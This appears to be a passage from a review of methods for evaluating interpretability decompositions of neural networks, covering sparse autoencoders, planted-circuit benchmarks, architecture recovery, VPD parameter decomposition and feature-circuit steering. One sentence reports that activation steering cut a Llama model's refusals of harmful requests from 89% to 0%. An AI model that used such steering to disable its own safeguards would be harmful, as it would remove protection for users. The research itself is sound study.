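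Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because real features are correlated. But their artificial data may be harder in another way, because its active features are more crowded and so harder to separate. It has one active feature for every five dimensions, while the SAEs they trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B had one for every 7 to 29. TopK's success shows that the version with equally common directions can be solved, so it is fair to fault the other three designs for failing on it. The low scores on the version with rare directions are harder to interpret.

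For the negative control, they trained SAEs on real language models with one part fixed at random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. They froze one or the other. In a milder version, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

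The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs, and their features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. The soft-frozen SAEs also matched or beat the fully trained ones at changing one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

SAEs with a completely frozen part mostly did worse. They explained about 60% of the variance and scored around 0.6 on editing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for fully trained SAEs. One exception was a test of whether a single feature can predict a topic, where SAEs with a frozen decoder and fully trained SAEs both scored 0.70. Among 73,728 features, some will probably match any topic by chance.

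The soft-frozen SAEs can still learn a great deal despite their random starting points. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The high scores of the soft-frozen SAEs therefore show mainly that these tests don't distinguish approximate directions from fully trained ones.

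The completely frozen versions are a stricter baseline, and trained SAEs usually beat them, though by less than one might hope. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs, which seems right.

### From planted networks to natural ones

If a method can't find modules in an easy case where they were planted, we have little reason to trust it on a large language model. Gupta and colleagues make this argument for InterpBench, whose networks are tiny and each do only one task. The argument holds as long as the planted case is easier in every way that matters to the method. Plain EAP, for example, may have failed because the gradients were unusually small, which might not be true of an ordinary model.

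Success on these tests is weaker evidence than failure, because the planted structure often has the form that the method assumes. Most InterpBench networks implement each step of their program in a whole attention head or MLP block, the components that circuit searches look for. The artificial activations used to test SAEs are sums of a few directions, as SAEs assume. A natural network may instead spread one step over parts of many heads, or represent it in a form that nobody has thought of.

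Decomposition methods can perform much better on networks whose structure is known than on other networks. Only the circuits from purpose-built networks passed all of Shi and colleagues' tests, so it is safer to treat performance on known cases as an upper bound, as Lakhotia and Gravley advised for software.

Success would be stronger evidence if the planted structure suited the method less well. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks whose steps occupy subspaces instead of whole heads, and networks that contain many circuits at once. Researchers could also plant two interchangeable copies of a step, since backup heads are known to cause errors in circuit searches. Ideally, someone other than the method's developers would plant the structure and keep it secret until the method had produced its decomposition.

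## Evidence from use: what a decomposition lets people predict and change

On the pragmatic view, a decomposition is good if it helps people make correct predictions and precise changes, whether or not another decomposition would work equally well. In the small network with two copies of its input, for example, an account of either copy alone lets people predict the output but not stop it.

Incompatible explanations can pass one practical test and fail another. A pragmatist can reply that people should test a decomposition on several uses, since fewer explanations will pass every test. Whether people need a single answer also depends on the use. A company that files a description of its system with a regulator needs one that other analysts would reproduce, while an engineer fixing a fault may only need one that works.

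Bushnaq and colleagues found that a decomposition can work well on the kind of inputs it was trained on and badly on others. They replaced the four MLP blocks of a small language model with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a block using a few active features at a time. They trained one set on the original model's activations. When given those activations as input, these transcoders raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by as little as 0.18. When each transcoder also received the errors of the ones before it, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with those errors did badly without them, which suggests that they had partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes.

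### What maintainers need from a recovered architecture

*The Value of Software Architecture Recovery for Maintenance* derives requirements from how maintainers work (in teams, in small steps and on several parts of a program at once) and checks three tools against them. PKG simply reports a Java program's packages, which are much like folders. ACDC uses clustering, and ARC groups files by the topics of their words.

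| Requirement | PKG | ACDC (clustering) | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason for the structure | No | Only if its cluster names mean something | Only if its topics mean something |
| Can handle a system as large as Android | Yes | No, it crashed | No, it ran out of memory |
| Makes clear why a file is in its cluster | Yes | No | No |
| Small changes have small effects | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives the same result every time | Yes | Yes | No |
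| A change in one part leaves the others alone | Yes | Hard to predict | No |

PKG meets every requirement except the first, although it tells maintainers nothing that they couldn't see in the file browser.

ARC's worst result came from changing one letter in a comment, which produced a decomposition with a MoJoFM of only 61.4% with the old one. But ARC also gave different results when nothing had changed. Repeated runs on one version of Chukwa had an average MoJoFM of just under 72%. On a2a, the one-letter change and the repeated runs both gave about 90%, so much of the letter's apparent effect may be ARC's own randomness. Either way, maintainers couldn't tell what their changes had done to the architecture.

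ARC's explanations were poor too. Of the 100 topics it found in Hadoop, 67 contained the word "hadoop", and some were strings of two-letter fragments. One of Chukwa's topics was mostly words from the licence notice at the top of each file. Files can share such a topic without having any function in common.

The study compared the tools' output with its list and did not observe maintainers at work. It identifies obstacles to using a recovered architecture but does not measure how much time a good one would save.

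### Splitting weights into subcomponents

Parameter decomposition is a good test of the pragmatic view because its developers want both a faithful account of a network and the ability to edit it. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, 2025) introduced the idea of splitting a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, with few parts needed for any one input. Each part would take as much memory as the network itself if stored as a full set of weights. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, 2025) used smaller parts and tested them with random ablations. Work on both methods focused mainly on toy models, though other researchers applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small.

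Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a whole language model, apart from the matrices that convert words to and from activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), trains the following parts together:

1. Subcomponents: VPD approximates each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each with one read direction and one write direction. A subcomponent measures how strongly its input points in the read direction, then writes a matching amount in the write direction.
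2. A remainder: another matrix holds whatever the subcomponents of a weight matrix miss, so the total is exactly the original weights. This gives parameter faithfulness. VPD penalizes large remainders and requires that the network can do without them.
3. Causal importance: a second network predicts how much each subcomponent matters at each position in the text, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). A penalty on the total makes as few subcomponents as possible matter, which is the minimality requirement.
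4. Ablation: VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so essential ones stay intact and removable ones can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. The network's predictions should barely change.
5. Simplicity: an extra penalty falls most heavily on subcomponents that matter often. This encourages VPD to split a subcomponent that does two unrelated jobs.

The fourth step is stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant if they were only removed together. Removing only one changes the output by 5, so VPD has to mark both as important.

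The stricter test also rules out cheating. Someone could invent a separate component for every training text, give it an importance of 1 on that text and 0 elsewhere, and choose its weights to produce the right answer. With all the other components off, this would reproduce the network perfectly without explaining how the network works. The stricter test leaves some of the other components on, which would spoil the answers.

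VPD uses both random ablations and an adversarial search for the most damaging combination, because random ablations alone can miss serious faults. Suppose 100 subcomponents labeled unimportant contribute to an output, half adding 0.1 each and half subtracting 0.1 each. Removing each with 50% probability typically changes the output by about 0.5, but an adversarial search can find the combination that removes all the negative ones and raises the output by 5.

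The same example shows why a test with an unlimited adversary would be too strict. The small effects might be harmless noise that normally cancels out, and no realistic edit would remove exactly the 50 negative ones. Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition by making the adversary use the same ablation for every text in a batch, so it has to find systematic faults.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

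Each subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism can involve several matrices. VPD therefore has an optional clustering step, which looks for the grouping with the lowest description cost:

cost = Σ s × (log₂ k + α × r)

Here k is the number of components, s is the number of text positions where a component matters, and r is the number of subcomponents in that component. The first term is the information needed to identify which component matters, and the second is the information needed to describe that component. The researcher chooses α to set the balance between the two terms.

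Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two of them have one subcomponent each and each matter at 100 positions. Describing them separately takes 2,000 + 200α bits. If they always matter together, merging them reduces this to about 1,000 + 200α. If they never matter together, merging increases it to about 2,000 + 400α. If each matters at half of the positions where the other does, merging shortens the description only when α is below about 5.

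The algorithm starts with each subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, usually choosing among the mergers that give the best score. The final grouping is taken from the point where further merging stops improving the score. Because the algorithm only considers whether subcomponents matter at the same position, it can miss a mechanism whose parts act on different words. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the clusters, since they found most subcomponents easy enough to interpret individually.

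### How well the subcomponents describe the model

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 mattered at each position in the text. The original model's loss was 2.71. It was 2.72 with all the subcomponents but no remainder, 2.84 under random ablation, and 2.94 with only the subcomponents that mattered. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the gap between 2.71 and 2.94 is larger than it seems.

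The decomposition held up less well against a long adversarial search for damaging ablations. The divergence between the ablated and original predictions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Some subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think much more robustness is achievable.

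To test interpretability, they showed a language model several passages where a subcomponent mattered and one where it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Once they ignored importances below 0.1, VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way. (Scores like this can be high even for networks with random weights, as earlier work on sparse autoencoders showed.)

Two other results are stronger evidence for VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half the original number to four times as many, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above). Transcoders used nearly all their features, however many they had. VPD also raised the loss by a similar amount, 0.32 to 0.42, whether or not errors from earlier layers were present. The best transcoders raised it less under the conditions they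 were trained for, but much more under others.

Many subcomponents also span several attention heads. In layer 1, one pair of subcomponents makes the model attend to recent words through several heads at once. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other query subcomponents barely reduced it. Someone who studied one head at a time would see only part of this mechanism.

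### A pronoun and a bracket

Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponents to study two predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They ran two searches for the subcomponents behind this prediction. One required only that the prediction survive when the other subcomponents were off, and the other also required it to survive random and adversarial ablations. The table shows the probability of the right pronoun under each kind of ablation, for this sentence and a similar one about a prince.

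| Circuit | Subcomponents | Rest switched off | Random ablation | Adversarial ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princess, simple search | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
| Princess, strict search | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Prince, strict search | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part circuit is easy to understand. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost", and another detects the verb and favours a pronoun. Some predictions based on this explanation are correct. Removing the first path's last subcomponent from the full model changes the model's top answer to "his", and the same six parts produce "her" in a sentence about a lady.

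The simple search found six subcomponents for the prince too. With only these active, the model predicts "his" even for the princess, which suggests that male pronouns are its default.

The six-part circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out parts that favour other words. The circuit is enough to produce "her", but it is much weaker evidence of how the full model divides probability among the possible words. The strict circuits for the princess and the prince share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, a Jaccard similarity of 0.44.

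In the second case, given the text "< u , v", the model assigns a probability of 0.547 to a closing angle bracket. The strict search found 158 subcomponents, and the simple search found 14. Removing one of two MLP subcomponents from the full model lowered the bracket's probability to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then favoured other closing marks, so these subcomponents seem to help determine which kind of bracket it predicts.

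Simple ablation can be misleading, as it was for the output subcomponents of layer 1's attention at the last position. Removing them from the full model lowered the probability to 0.015, but removing them from the strict circuit, with everything else switched off, left it at about 1. From the second test alone, they would have seemed unimportant. Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full-model result.

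Bushnaq and colleagues followed only the strongest links in these circuits. Their diagrams show how much one subcomponent influences another on a particular text, but nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone.

### Editing the model by hand

To test whether the decomposition helps with editing, Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". The edit had to target emoticons specifically, because most colons aren't part of one. They found six subcomponents in layer 2 that are active almost only on the first character of emoticons, and replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with a direction that favours the letter "o". This made "o" more likely after these characters.

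They compared the edit with a LoRA, a small trainable correction to the same weight matrix. They trained LoRAs to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects by how much the predictions changed on the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) either side of an emoticon, and on text in general.

A LoRA trained on ten examples balanced producing "o" against leaving nearby text alone better than the hand edit did, but it did worse on text in general. With 947 examples, the LoRA was better on both measures. The hand edit's advantage is that people can understand it, and it may be useful when training examples are scarce.

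This demonstration is encouraging, but the test favoured the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues say they cherry-picked a task for which the model had dedicated subcomponents. They also measured success only where the edited subcomponent was active, so emoticons where it was inactive didn't count as failures. The LoRAs were trained on examples from those same places, so their training data also depended on the decomposition.

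### The evidence for VPD

Stability is VPD's weakest point. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with five random seeds and matched each subcomponent to the most similar one from another seed. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for read directions and 0.48 for write directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole subcomponents it was 0.28, partly because the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of their read and write similarities. Clustering subcomponents into components raised the average only to 0.32. Two kinds of transcoder trained in the usual way scored 0.81 and 0.61.

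Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much disagreement between seeds matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, and that faithfulness is probably more important than agreement between seeds. This is a reasonable pragmatic position, but it means that "the model has a subcomponent for emoticons" describes only one decomposition until someone shows that the others support the same predictions and edits.

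| Kind of evidence | What the VPD study provides |
|---|---|
| Theory | An argument against some false decompositions, but no proof that only one is right |
| Reference decomposition | None |
| Scores | Number of subcomponents needed, and how well they reproduce the model |
| Stability | Little change in the number in use, but only moderate similarity across seeds |
| Comparison with other methods | Transcoders, on accuracy, interpretability and feature splitting |
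| Intervention | Random, adversarial and targeted ablations |
| Whether different circuits compute the same thing | Short and long circuits for the same prediction, but no comparison across seeds |
| Known structure | Toy models, mostly in earlier work, but no test on a randomized language model |
| Use | One hand edit, on a favourable task |

### Steering with circuits of features

A circuit can also be useful even if only some of its properties are stable. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find directions they could use to reduce toxic text, anger and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They linked two features in neighbouring SAE layers if both were active on the same prompt and their directions were at least slightly similar. They kept the 30 links that best distinguished prompts with the behaviour from prompts without it. In each layer,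 they averaged the directions of the linked features and shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction.

When new prompts were drawn for Gemma-2-2B, the links had a Jaccard similarity to the original ones of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering directions were much more stable, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. These figures come from only two samples of prompts.

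Averaging explains how the directions can be similar even when the links differ. Suppose each feature has a similarity of 0.5 to one common direction and the features are otherwise unrelated. Any two features then have a similarity of only 0.25, but the averages of two groups of eight with no features in common have a similarity of 0.73. Someone can therefore use either group to steer the model, even though the groups give different answers about which features carry the behaviour.

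In another experiment, Saadatinia and colleagues changed the contrast prompts but kept the prompts with the behaviour. The table compares the results with the original circuit. The last column shows how much steering lowered the average score for the behaviour. The random resplits changed both sets of prompts.

| Behaviour and contrast prompts | Overlap of links | Similarity of directions | Reduction in behaviour |
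|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, original | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity, new sample from the same source | 0.818 | 0.944 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity, Wikipedia | 0.364 | 0.646 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity, general web text | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy, original | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy, new sample from the same source | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy, random resplits | 0.224 | 0.767 | 0.073 |
| Sycophancy, general web text | 0 | 0.350 | 0 |

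Link overlap predicts the effect poorly. Two of the sycophancy rows have an overlap of about 0.2, but one circuit hardly worked and the other worked as well as the original. The similarity of the directions distinguishes them better.

### Are sparse autoencoders useful in practice?

Saadatinia and colleagues tested their SAE-based steering method on four datasets with each of two models. They counted a result as valid if steering lowered the behaviour score by at least 0.02 and kept the text's perplexity, a rough check on fluency, between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. Their method was the only one with a valid result in all eight cases, and it had the largest reduction in three. A method that shifts attention heads without an SAE had the largest reduction in four cases but no valid result in three others. The SAE-based method was therefore more dependable, though it often reduced the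 behaviour score by less.

How much the learned features contributed is less clear. In Gemma, replacing the trained SAE with a random one shrank the reduction in toxicity only from 0.075 to 0.062. For sycophancy in Gemma and both behaviours tested in Llama, the random SAE gave no valid result, so the learned features did matter there.

A single-layer version of the method reduced sycophancy in Llama more than the full method did (0.193 against 0.128) and kept perplexity closer to normal. This is evidence against Saadatinia and colleagues' conclusion that intervening in several layers is also necessary.

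Strong steering had small side effects on general ability, lowering scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. In a separate test, it cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 89% to 0%. Saadatinia and colleagues call the resulting text coherent, but its median perplexity was 2.7 times the normal level, well above their limit of 1.5 in the main experiment.

Other evidence on SAEs is also mixed. Saadatinia and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark as evidence that standard SAEs can do worse than simpler linear methods. They also cite later work in which choosing features by their causal influence, rather than by how active they are, largely closed the gap. An SAE's usefulness therefore depends on both its features and how people choose among them.

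### One circuit, several uses

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, a software library for testing the same circuit in several ways. It has 13 search algorithms, six main checks and seven applications. The checks cover stability, two kinds of faithfulness, robustness to rewording and other prompt changes, comparison with random circuits, and transfer to a related task. The applications include pruning a model, storing its less important parts at lower precision, fine-tuning selected parts and editing facts.

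A circuit can do well on the checks and still be a poor guide for some applications, because those applications use a different part of the ranking than the checks do. Suppose two searches rank 100 attention heads, agreeing on the top ten but ordering the other 90 at random. The two ten-head circuits are identical, so they overlap perfectly and are equally faithful. Fine-tuning the top ten heads would change the same heads in both cases, but pruning the bottom 30 from each ranking would remove two sets with only about ten heads in common.

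Applications need their own baselines. CircuitKIT lets researchers compare fine-tuning a circuit's parts with fine-tuning an equal number of random parts. If fine-tuning the random parts works as well, the improvement came from the training and is not evidence for the circuit.

An optional check measures whether an application still works when researchers repeat the search. Seth and colleagues combine three scores between 0 and 1 into a reliability index:

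reliability = 3 ÷ (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃)

R₁ measures how well the rankings agree across searches, R₂ measures the average size of the effect, and R₃ measures how little the effect varies. If the average effect is 10 points and its standard deviation is 8, R₃ is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. With R₁ at 0.9 and R₂ at 0.8, the index is 0.41, while the ordinary average is 0.63, because one low score reduces the index more than it reduces the average. However, R₁ is 0.5 even when the rankings are unrelated, so researchers should also report the three scores separately.

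Seth and colleagues used a single seed in their application studies and left a larger test of reliability to future work. Bushnaq and colleagues already have decompositions of one model from five seeds, so they could look for emoticon subcomponents in each and repeat the hand edit. If the edit worked equally well in all five, its success would not depend on which decomposition they used.
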